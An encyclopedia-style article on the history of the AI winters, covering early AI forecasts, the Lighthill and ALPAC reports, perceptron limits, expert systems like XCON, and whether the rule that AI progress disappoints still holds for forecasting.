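# The AI winters and the expectation that AI progress would always disappoint

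## What an AI winter is, and the rule of thumb the winters left behind

An AI winter is a period in which funding for artificial intelligence (AI) research, and interest in it, shrink after the field fails to meet expectations. Histories usually list two, one from about 1974 to 1980 and another from 1987 into the 1990s. Many people concluded from them that AI takes longer, or does less, than forecasts say, and that it is sensible to move any forecast later. Since about 2012, forecasts based on that rule of thumb have often underestimated the pace of progress, although some promises, mostly about using AI in ordinary work, have still been fulfilled late.

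The phrase "AI winter" plays on "nuclear winter" and was already in use in 1984, when the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott opened a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In the transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), he describes a worst case of failed projects and lost funding, "called the 'AI Winter' by some", and adds that it probably won't happen.

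The dates of the AI winters are disputed. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that the cuts of the 1970s hurt a few famous laboratories while the field as a whole kept growing. Membership in SIGART, the AI interest group within the computing society ACM, grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Haigh accepts the later winter, but in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) he says it lasted two decades. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, counts both winters and ends the later one in the mid-1990s.

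Some of this disagreement comes from the definition, since funding and interest need not fall together, and neither measures technical progress. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* that combined attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. Yet in those years dictation software became usable on home computers, and commercial machines began reading the digits on bank checks with a technique that most AI textbooks of the early 1980s had left out.

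### Two ways of building AI

The textbooks of that time covered symbolic AI, meaning programs built from hand-written symbols, rules and search procedures. A search procedure tries sequences of steps until one reaches the goal. An expert system is a symbolic program that applies if-then rules gathered from human specialists in a narrow field. To build one, an engineer interviews a specialist, writes candidate rules, runs them on test cases, traces each mistake to the rule that caused it, and asks the specialist for a correction. XCON, which worked out the configuration of computers ordered from the manufacturer DEC, started with 480 such rules.

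The check readers used a neural network, a program of many simple connected units whose connection strengths, or weights, are learned from examples. An early one, Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron of the late 1950s, took input from a 400-pixel camera and passed it through 512 adjustable weights to eight outputs. Training adjusted the weights to make the outputs fit the sample pictures better, without anyone writing rules for what the camera saw.

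A network with a single layer of adjustable weights can recognize only a limited range of patterns. Extra layers remove that limit but make it hard to know which of the many weights to change when the answer is wrong. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how a method called backpropagation deals with this problem. It works backward from the error at the output, calculates how much each weight contributed, and adjusts each one a little. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, has dominated AI since about 2012. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are deep learning systems that produce text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next.

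Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Training is often the part of building a system that uses the most compute, according to USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which a US government commission wrote for Congress. For deep learning, researchers have measured scaling laws, formulas that link a model's error to its size, data and compute. So a developer can often improve a neural network by buying more chips and collecting more data, whereas an expert system improves only as fast as people can write and repair its rules.

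### Measuring and forecasting

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. USCC cautions that a system with a high score may not perform as well in real use, especially when the test is narrow, flawed or easy to game. A more recent measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. A system with a three-hour time horizon at 80% success completes four in five tasks that take a skilled person about three hours. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the survey term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

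When a group forecasts a date, the usual summary is the median, the middle answer when all are sorted, because one extreme answer affects it less than it would an average. One person's forecast can also have a median, the year by which that person thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. People confuse the two, and both leave out information. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that human-level AI for non-physical work would arrive before 2100 (strictly, that most of the panel would agree it had). If it did arrive, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of arrival by 2039. Someone who held exactly those views would give it a 40% chance by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039, and the summary "experts expect it in 2050" leaves out both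 figures.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy of them should happen. A single hit or miss therefore proves little. A superforecaster is someone with a record of accurate forecasts on questions that have since been scored, though those questions may have had nothing to do with AI.

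### The slower-than-expected rule

The lesson of the winters, the slower-than-expected rule, consists of three separate statements: announced dates slip, systems do less than their makers claim, and anyone who hears a forecast about AI should therefore expect a later date than the one given.

Missed dates and inflated claims are easy to find in AI's past. Roger Schank of Yale admitted to an audience in 1984 that work he had expected to finish within ten years was still unfinished after ten. Around 1971, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU seemed to converse fluently about a table of toy blocks, but much of that impression came from a dialogue that Winograd later described as carefully scripted. In 2021, Fortune's *A.I. keeps on trucking despite threats of a long and cold winter* still described "slower-than-anticipated progress", with driverless cars as one example.

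Moving forecasts later is advice about the future and needs its own test. Suppose that in January 2030 a company announces a program for checking contracts, promising to release it by the end of 2032 and claiming it will catch 95% of errors. An independent panel is doubtful and gives a median date of mid-2036. The program comes out in mid-2034 and catches 97% of the errors in a test set of 1,000 contracts.

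The statement that dates slip holds here, because the program arrived eighteen months after the announced date. But it scored 97% against a claimed 95%, so the statement that systems do less than claimed fails. A listener who followed the advice by adding three years to every AI forecast would have gained nothing, even though the company's date did slip. The panel's date would move from mid-2036 to mid-2039, and its error would grow from two years to five. The company's date would move from the end of 2032 to the end of 2035, which is still eighteen months off, but too late instead of too early.

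The program might also appear on schedule in December 2032 but catch only 60% of the errors. The date has slipped if the forecast was for a program that catches 95% of errors, but not if it was for a product with a certain name. Whoever scores the forecast has to decide beforehand which of these was forecast. A good deal of argument about past AI forecasts comes from deciding this afterward.

Moving a new forecast later because past forecasts were too early also assumes that the new forecast resembles the old ones in who made it and what it is about, and that the forecaster has not already adjusted for the past error. In the example, the panel had already adjusted, so the listener corrected for the same error a second time.

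### Capability, deployment and effect

Forecasts about AI can be wrong about capability, deployment, or economic and social effects. Capability is what a system can do when tested. Deployment is how widely and reliably people use it in ordinary work. Economic and social effects are the changes that result, such as changes in prices, output or jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute makes much the same distinction in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first report on its monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, which covers "capabilities, adoption, and impact".

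The contract checker could catch 97% of errors and still go unused for years because insurers refuse to cover its mistakes. Even if every law firm bought it, legal bills might hardly fall, because checking contracts was never a large part of the bill. Senator finds this second problem in the expert systems of the 1980s. Some diagnosed illness, but diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job, so automating it did little for the doctor's productivity. If diagnosis took up a tenth of a doctor's working week, even a perfect program could free at most a tenth of the week.

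So someone can forecast AI capabilities correctly and still be badly wrong about their effects, and disappointment about one is weak evidence about the other. The distinction also matters for people who expect human-level AI to take a long time. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, forecasters who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. But, as Epoch AI points out, a person can expect scores to climb quickly and still expect HLMI to be far off because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it.

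### Whose forecast was it?

The best-known overestimates of AI came from the field's founders. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to take over every human function in organizations in "much less than 25 years". The founders also had an incentive to be optimistic. Early AI produced little of commercial value, so the field's health depended, as Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM, on persuading rich sponsors that spectacular success was close.

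Company leaders are in a similar position today, and their forecasts differ widely from those of other experts. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarizing the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, cites industry leaders who predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. Experts on average gave a 23% chance that rapid progress matching some of those claims would occur by 2030. The gap was at least as wide on economic effects. Some leaders predicted overall unemployment of 10% to 20% or more by 2030, while the median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2%.

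Surveyed researchers have a different record from the founders. In 2016, 352 of them gave dates for 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared those dates with events after the release of ChatGPT and judged them on the whole "just right". Superforecasters, unlike either group, earned their name by having their forecasts scored. A 2022 tournament rewarded 169 participants, superforecasters and subject specialists, for accuracy. The two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so the result doesn't measure the accuracy of AI forecasts alone.

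Forecasts from different groups can be years apart even on a single narrow question. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would reach a time horizon of eight hours on software tasks at 80% success. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Adding a few years to "the forecast" therefore gives a different date depending on whose forecast is used.

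### Timeline, 1956 to 2026

Most of the dates below come from Senator and from Haigh's columns. The fear of another winter has lasted into the present boom. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) asked whether customers' and investors' doubts would turn into one, and in December MIT Technology Review (2025) described the year as a reckoning.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1956 | Researchers meet at Dartmouth College for the workshop from which the field dates itself |
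| 1966 | The ALPAC committee reports unfavorably on machine translation, and US funding for it dries up |
| 1969 | Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert publish a book on the limits of single-layer neural networks |
| 1973 | James Lighthill, reporting to Britain's Science Research Council, opposes funding for a general science of machine intelligence |
| About 1974–1980 | First AI winter, by the usual dating |
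| Early 1980s | Companies and governments pour money into expert systems |
| 1984 | McDermott's panel discusses the danger of an "AI Winter" |
| 1986 | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams publish their paper on backpropagation; attendance at AI conferences peaks |
| 1987 into the 1990s | Second AI winter |
| 1997 | IBM's Deep Blue defeats the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov |
| 2012 | A breakthrough in computer vision brings deep learning to the fore |
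| 2017 | Researchers introduce the transformer, the network design behind large language models |
| Late 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2025 | Press and investors debate whether a new winter is coming |
| May 2026 | The evaluation group METR reports a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, at 80% success, for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model |

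## The first predictions and why the early programs stalled, 1956 to 1974

### What the founders predicted

On November 14, 1957, a year after the Dartmouth workshop, Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech to operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He had written it with Allen Newell, his colleague at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, and it was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics took seriously. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

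The long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) show the basis for Simon's predictions. Simon admitted that successful programs were "still very few". One, which he and Newell had written with the programmer Clifford Shaw, proved theorems in logic. Another learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and others designed small electric motors or played a fair game of checkers. Simon was excited by the use of heuristics, rules of thumb that usually help but guarantee nothing. He thought they would let computers handle the loosely defined problems that fill an executive's day, such as drafting a sick-leave policy. A computer did not beat the world chess champion until 1997, thirty years later than predicted.

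In 1960 Simon made his most quoted forecast, that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked the original text and found that the sentence comes from a passage about comparative advantage, the principle that people and machines each end up with the tasks where their lead over the other is largest or their lag is smallest. Simon expected people to keep work in rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, along with some problem solving and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI.

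That defense only partly works. Comparative advantage holds even when one side is better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary, for example, still gains by leaving the typing to him. So people could have kept their jobs in the 1980 that Simon predicted even if machines could do every one of them. Simon made a moderate forecast about employment alongside a bolder one about capability, which failed.

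The mathematician I. J. Good was more careful with his dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until sometime between about 1972 and 1989. This assumed that one would be built within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year when machines would take over the hardest problems of science. By 1970 he expected a machine that surpassed every human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years. These predictions were for somewhat different achievements, but his central date moved sixteen years later between 1962 and 1970.

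Marvin Minsky, who cofounded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years, but the quotation is probably unreliable. Minsky denied having said it and circulated a rebuttal. Muehlhauser lists reasons to distrust the article, which Brad Darrach wrote about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described Shakey as able to roam the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said that he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who estimated that it would take four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky taking this view before 1981.

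The founders' forecasts are also a poor guide to what the rest of the field believed. In 1972 Donald Michie of Edinburgh surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. He asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| In more than 50 years | 42% |

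The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The median answer was between 1992 and 2022, and about three-quarters of the respondents expected to wait more than twenty years. Nobody asked how confident they were. Most specialists were already far more cautious than Simon had been, and they answered before the best-known attack on their field was published.

### Combinatorial explosion

Most of the early programs worked by search, and the difficulty with search is easiest to see in chess. Suppose every position has 30 possible moves and a computer can examine 1,000 positions a second. To look two moves ahead, one by each player, it must examine 30 × 30 = 900 final positions.

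| Moves ahead | Final positions | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 0.9 seconds |
| 4 | 810,000 | 13.5 minutes |
| 6 | 729 million | 8.4 days |
| 8 | 656 billion | 21 years |

Each extra pair of moves multiplies the work by 900, so a computer 900 times faster can search only eight moves ahead in the time the old one took to search six. This rapid growth in the number of combinations is called the combinatorial explosion, and it is why better hardware helps very little.

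The number of possibilities also explodes when a program looks for a mathematical proof, since each step allows many next steps. In the survey of AI that opens the *Lighthill Report* (1973), the British applied mathematician James Lighthill named the failure to recognize the implications of this explosion as the one general cause of the field's disappointments. Theoretical work later supported him. Thomas Haigh recounts in *Communications of the ACM* that during the 1970s researchers found many central problems in planning, reasoning and game playing to be NP-complete or worse. No known method for solving an NP-complete problem avoids explosive growth in every case.

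Heuristics can limit the combinatorial explosion. A chess program that considers only the five most promising moves in each position and looks eight moves ahead has 390,625 final positions to examine, which takes six and a half minutes instead of 21 years. But the program needs a way to pick those five moves, and in the 1960s that knowledge came from people. The Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham, replying to Lighthill, gave an everyday example of a heuristic: to get from Cambridge to Edinburgh, go first to London. That rule works for the journey but doesn't help with playing chess or proving theorems, so every new subject needed new rules.

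McCarthy protested that AI researchers had recognized the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. They had, and they used heuristics to deal with it, but they had no way of producing good heuristics for a new subject without a person who already understood it. Lighthill found that programs written to solve problems in general always performed disappointingly on actual problems, while good results came from programs packed with detailed knowledge of one field. His example was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. The best chess programs of 1972 played about as well as an experienced amateur at an English county club.

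### Small worlds and the first-step fallacy

Researchers also limited the explosion by shrinking the world that a program had to deal with. Winograd's SHRDLU conversed about toy blocks on a table. The command "put the pyramid on the block in the box" can mean that a pyramid standing on a block should go into the box, or that a pyramid should go onto a block that is in the box. With a dozen objects on the table, a program can check whether any pyramid is standing on a block and, if none is, rule out the first meaning.

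Lighthill admired the work but pointed out that a large computer and very sophisticated programming were barely enough for a slow conversation about this tiny world. To handle a kitchen or an office, the program would need to store everything in the room and much of what people know about such things, and each addition would create more combinations to check.

Machine translation could not be confined to a small world. *Language and Machines* (1966), a report by ALPAC, a committee that advised US government agencies on the subject, reproduces four systems' translations of the same Russian article about space biology. Russian uses one word for "world" and "peace", and one system printed both meanings, producing "countries of the world/peace". Another translated the phrase for cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics", and a third translated the term for guinea pigs as "maritime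 piglets". A sentence with ten words of two meanings each has 1,024 possible readings. A human translator knows that a biologist is writing about cells, but the programs had dictionaries and some grammar, and no knowledge of biology to help them choose.

The committee also cited a comprehension test in which readers of unedited machine translations of physics texts scored 29% lower and were 21% slower than readers of human translations. After an editor corrected the machine translations, the gaps shrank to 13% and 11%. But when Georgetown University tried such editing in 1962, after eight years of work on machine translation, the edited text took slightly longer to produce and cost more than human translation.

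Yet a public demonstration by Georgetown and IBM in 1954, using 49 selected sentences and a 250-word vocabulary, had gone very well. The ALPAC committee printed some of the results, such as "TNT is produced from coal", beside output from ten years later. It observed that the older samples were easier to read and called such early results "deceptively encouraging".

In 1982 a writer for *Fortune*, whom Muehlhauser quotes, called this mistake the "first-step fallacy". People make it when they see a simple program work and conclude that they are already on the way to a machine with practical intelligence. A demonstration on 250 words doesn't show whether a method will work on 25,000, because that depends on how fast the computing time and the errors grow as words are added. To find out, someone would have to build the system at two or three sizes and compare them. Early success does sometimes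 carry over to larger systems, as it did with neural networks, but researchers learned that neural networks improve as they grow by measuring larger and larger ones.

### Perceptrons and scarce compute

Rosenblatt's perceptron avoided hand-written rules but had a different limit. A single-layer perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and answers "yes" if the sum is greater than a threshold. The standard example of something it cannot learn is "exclusive or", or XOR, where the right answer is "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is on. Write 1 for on and 0 for off, and call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. Four conditions must hold:

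- With both inputs off, the answer is "no", so 0 ≤ *t*.
- With only the first input on, the answer is "yes", so *a* > *t*.
- With only the second input on, the answer is "yes", so *b* > *t*.
- With both inputs on, the answer is "no", so *a* + *b* ≤ *t*.

The second and third conditions together require *a* + *b* to be greater than 2*t*. Since *t* is at least zero, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* must be greater than *t*. This contradicts the fourth condition, so training cannot succeed because no suitable weights exist.

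One extra layer solves the problem. One unit turns on when at least one input is on, and another turns on only when both are. A final unit turns on if the first is on and the second is off. These weights are easy to set by hand for two inputs, but a network with thousands of inputs has to learn them. When Minsky and Seymour Papert published their proofs about the limits of simple perceptrons in 1969, the paper on backpropagation, a method for learning such weights, was still seventeen years away. Money for neural network research soon "dwindled to almost nothing", according to a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that Muehlhauser quotes. The loss of funding reflected a reasonable judgment about the perceptrons of the time, but the proofs did not show that larger networks would fail.

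Computers were also very slow. In 1961 Minsky thought it just possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times faster than that machine. In the chess example above, that speedup lets a program that considers all 30 moves look about four moves further ahead, and one that considers only the best five look about nine moves further. Faster computers therefore helped search only a little unless people had supplied heuristics.

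Limited computing power held back neural networks more directly. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that simulated networks had at most a few thousand nerve cells, while the human brain had, by his estimate, ten billion. (The modern figure is 86 billion.) Even with a good training method, researchers of the 1960s could not have built a network of useful size.

### How funders withdrew support

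Machine translation lost its funding first. The ALPAC committee, led by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, asked whether the work was likely to save money soon, the reason most of it had been funded. The committee found little need for machine translation. About 500 translators had registered for work with the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. The committee recommended cutting support for short-term translation projects.

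The ALPAC committee wanted research on language by computer to continue. Pierce recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, at four or five centers, because small experiments had proved "seriously deceptive". The officials who forwarded his statement feared that the report alone might cause agencies to stop funding that research too. Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the report ended substantial US funding of machine translation for about twenty years and persuaded other scientists that it was hopeless. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that by 1967 only a few American institutions still had projects, among them Georgetown, the University of Texas and the CIA.

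The turning point in Britain was the survey Lighthill wrote for the Science Research Council in 1972, after two months of reading and correspondence. He approved of practical automation and of computer models of the brain, and thought the two would do better apart. He placed a third category between them, "Building Robots", which included programs for chess and conversation. He thought this work had failed and gave no good reason to treat AI as a single science. Haigh writes that the council commissioned the survey to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh.

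The council published replies alongside it. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland argued that the middle category was the basic research on which the other two depended, though he conceded that much British work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories. Needham mostly agreed with Lighthill. Michie complained that Lighthill had not asked the leading Americans for their opinions, although the American effort was at least twenty times the size of the British one. McCarthy remarked in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill cited many authors but no specific papers.

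These objections had little effect. According to the historical overview in Lighthill and colleagues, the British academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, though some research went on. Large-scale funding returned only with the Alvey program in the early 1980s.

Lighthill's own expectations were partly right. He reported a general view that no highly general learning system would appear in the twentieth century, and none did. He also thought handwriting recognition was "completely out of reach", which the bank-check readers of the 1990s disproved.

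In the United States, the main sponsor was the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency, ARPA, which became DARPA in the early 1970s. During the 1960s it gave large sums to MIT, Stanford and Carnegie with few conditions. Then, during the Vietnam War, Congress grew worried about military influence over universities and required the department's basic research to have a direct military use. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (National Academies Press) and *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2009), a history by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, date this rule, the Mansfield Amendment, to 1969, but Haigh dates the law that bound ARPA to 1973.

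Accounts differ on how much money the laboratories lost. Technology's Stories reports that ARPA cut AI funding when the promised thinking machines failed to appear, and the roboticist Hans Moravec recalled talk at the agency of cutting two-million-dollar contracts to almost nothing to teach a lesson to researchers who had promised too much. The National Academies Press account, which draws on published histories and interviews, says funding for the three big universities did not fall much, while demands for interim reports and usable results grew. Robotics did lose funding after Lighthill's survey prompted an American review, and the loss hurt the Stanford Research Institute.

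One such dispute arose over a speech recognition program. In 1971 DARPA committed $3 million a year to it for five years. The official in charge wanted a system that understood 10,000 words from any speaker, but his advisers reduced the goal to 1,000 words from a limited number of people in a quiet room. HARPY, a system from Carnegie Mellon, came closest to this goal and may have exceeded it. But nobody had fully settled at the start how to test the systems. Some DARPA managers concluded that the program had failed, and the agency did not pay for the planned second stage.

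### Was there a general winter in the 1970s?

Haigh disputes the usual story, which combines these events into one AI winter. His main evidence is that membership of SIGART, ACM's AI group, almost tripled between 1973 and 1978, after roughly doubling in the four years before. ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. Haigh also found that use of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in English-language books rose steadily through the 1970s, after stalling in the mid-1960s, which most histories treat as a golden age. In the slides for a talk, *Artificial Intelligence*, he adds that the 1970s were also when AI textbooks multiplied and the subject entered the ordinary computer science curriculum.

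He argues that the decade has a gloomy reputation because the people who gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs came from the few laboratories that suffered.

Membership figures alone cannot settle the question, because a field can gain members while it loses grants. But evidence about funding and activity in the United States points the same way. Nilsson calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" and says that the promise of applications kept overall funding up. The computer designer Danny Hillis remembered finding MIT's AI laboratory in a state of "explosive growth" in 1974, the year the winter supposedly began.

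Haigh is therefore probably right that the field as a whole had no winter in the 1970s, if a winter requires both funding and interest to shrink. But machine translation in the United States, neural networks and British AI research each had a decline that deserves the name. Researchers across the field also became less willing to predict human-level machines. A collection of published forecasts that Muehlhauser examined contains only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992.

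### The contemporaries who judged better

Some people saw the difficulties at the time. At a panel discussion in 1961, Shannon said that pattern recognition, judgment and insight were unusually hard for computers, and that efficient machines for such work might need a different design. He imagined a machine in which large groups of components worked together and no single component had an easily described function. This fairly describes a modern neural network, although Shannon expected no spectacular results from such research for a decade or two. In 1963 he wrote that a machine would need some notion of meaning to translate well, and that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

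Pierce spoke at the same event, five years before his committee reported on translation. He said he was no expert on computers. McCarthy told him that his view was out of date, and Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" He noticed that the optimists had given no dates for their predictions and no way to check them, but he did not claim that machines would never do these things.

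The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most detailed criticism in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He observed that work on games, translation and pattern recognition had started with striking successes and then made little progress. He attributed this to how people solve problems. A good chess player notices at once which part of the board matters, without running through long lists of moves, and a listener uses the situation to settle what an ambiguous word means. Dreyfus argued that no amount of rules and search could reproduce this ability. Muehlhauser, who had expected the report to be weak, judged it largely correct about the methods of the 1960s and for roughly the right reasons.

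Dreyfus was wrong, or at least careless, about how widely his argument applied. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", though other passages show that he meant a computer programmed with the symbolic methods of the day. Taken literally, the claim is false, because deep learning runs on digital computers. He also emphasized how badly computers played chess, and in 1967 he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. Programs eventually mastered chess by combining search with hand-written knowledge, an approach he had dismissed. His tone, beginning with his comparison of AI to alchemy, made it easier for AI researchers to ignore him, and those who did reply often misdescribed his arguments.

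Skeptics could reason badly too. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that a theorem in logic by Kurt Gödel ruled out machine intelligence, but he didn't explain why it wouldn't also rule out intelligent brains.

Muehlhauser tried to work out what he would have believed in those years. If he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to people like Simon and Minsky, he thinks he might well have accepted their forecasts. With more than 40 hours, he would probably have been closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus. He adds that he can never know how he would have reacted to Dreyfus's report if he hadn't known what happened over the next fifty years.

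## Expert systems and the collapse of the late 1980s

Lighthill had noticed that the programs that worked, such as DENDRAL, were packed with detailed knowledge of one field. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, one of DENDRAL's creators, turned this observation into a method. His group later wrote Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections, and then removed its medical rules to leave a general program, Emycin, that could use rules about other subjects. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, Feigenbaum insisted that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a highly skilled professional.

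### How an expert system works

An expert system stores its rules separately from the facts of the case it is working on. It looks for rules whose conditions match the facts, applies one of them and updates the facts, which may allow another rule to apply. It repeats this cycle until the job is done.

The best-known expert system was DEC's XCON, also called R1, which worked out where each part of a VAX computer should go. Suppose an order includes a multiplexer, a circuit board that connects several terminals to one computer. The board needs two slots in a backplane, the row of sockets that boards plug into, and some space on a panel for its cables. The backplane has four free slots, but the cabinet has no panel with room. Four rules deal with this:

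1. If the task is placing boards, the next board is a multiplexer without panel space, and a backplane has enough free slots, switch to the task of checking panel space.
2. If the task is checking panel space and no panel has room, add a panel to the order.
3. If the task is checking panel space and a panel has room, reserve the room for the multiplexer and go back to placing boards.
4. If the task is placing boards, the next board has its panel space, and a backplane has enough free slots, put the board there and subtract the slots it uses.

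At the start, only rule 1 matches the facts. It changes the task, so rule 2 matches and adds the missing panel. Rule 3 can then reserve the space, and rule 4 puts the board in, leaving two free slots. Nobody programmed this sequence, and if the cabinet had already contained a panel with room, the program would have gone straight from rule 1 to rule 3. John McDermott's *R1* (1980) prints the original of rule 1, which has eight conditions. Rules 2, 3 and 4 are simplified illustrations.

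### Why XCON paid

DEC sold the VAX with a choice of 420 components, and a typical order contained about 90. Customers often left out essential parts or chose parts that would not work together. Polit, who worked at DEC, describes in *R1 And Beyond* how technical editors had to examine the orders and write assembly instructions. The editors could not keep up, and many earlier attempts to automate the job had failed.

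The job suited an expert system because the rules nearly always supplied enough knowledge to choose the next step correctly. R1 applied about 800 rules to complete a layout, and on average three different rules could follow any given one. That allows about 3^800 possible sequences, a number with more than 380 digits. R1 did not have to search through them because its rules' conditions excluded wrong steps in advance. It sometimes had to try several arrangements, but only when ordering certain boards.

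In late 1979 six experts examined R1's work on 50 orders, spending one to two hours on each, and found 12 errors in its knowledge. After the developers corrected the rules, R1 handled all 50 orders correctly. This was a weak test because the same orders had exposed the errors. Polit reports that the version delivered in 1980 still needed a lot of work before DEC could depend on it.

XCON became dependable and saved DEC a great deal of money. A textbook by Russell and Norvig, which Muehlhauser quotes, estimates the saving at $40 million a year by 1986. DEC claimed slightly more for XCON and a related system together, but Time's *Technology* put XCON's saving at $25 million.

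### The money that followed

Other companies wanted the same result. Russell and Norvig write that nearly every major American corporation set up an AI group, and that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. IBM had 50 systems running when Time visited, and expected the number to double every year for the next few years. Du Pont had 200 and expected 2,000 by 1990. Most of these systems were much less valuable than XCON. By an earlier count, Du Pont had 100 systems that together saved about $10 million a year, or about $100,000 each.

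Researchers wrote many programs in Lisp, a language that ran slowly on ordinary computers. Two companies that grew out of MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp.

Governments joined in after Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982. The ministry wanted to overtake American computer makers by building machines that used many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge. It also hoped for machines that could hold conversations and interpret pictures. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total investment at ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million.

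Feigenbaum warned that Japan would take over computing as it had taken over televisions and motorcycles, and called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". Britain started the Alvey program with £350 million. American companies formed a research consortium, and in 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years.

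Robert Kahn of DARPA had conceived Strategic Computing as a broad research program. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* recounts that people at the time thought such a program impossible to sell in Washington. Robert Cooper, the agency's head, therefore helped build the pitch around the three military systems named in that title. A vehicle that drove itself across country was easier to explain to Congress than research on computer vision, but its failures were also much easier to see. Haigh notes that the plan assumed existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and needed only better hardware.

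### The 1984 panel

In 1984, when the boom was well under way, Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott behind R1) opened the panel on the "dark ages" of AI at a meeting of AI researchers in Austin. He described a worst case for five years later. DARPA's vehicles would have failed to drive, and Strategic Computing would have collapsed. The Fifth Generation would have come to nothing, and Japan's government would have left computing. Every startup would have failed, large companies would have lost interest, and researchers would be renaming their projects because nobody would pay for AI. He thought even a milder version was unlikely, but he wanted his colleagues to discipline themselves and educate the public to make sure it didn't happen.

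Roger Schank was more worried. He told the panel that a former student had asked him whether doomsday was coming, and he had said yes. He dismissed the press as irrelevant and expected the trouble to start with large companies, which he said were filling their AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject. When those groups produced less than expected, the companies' presidents would complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, over the heads of the people who funded the research. He also feared that the boom was drawing scientists into product development. Someone from DARPA had told him that the agency had more research money than there were researchers to spend it on.

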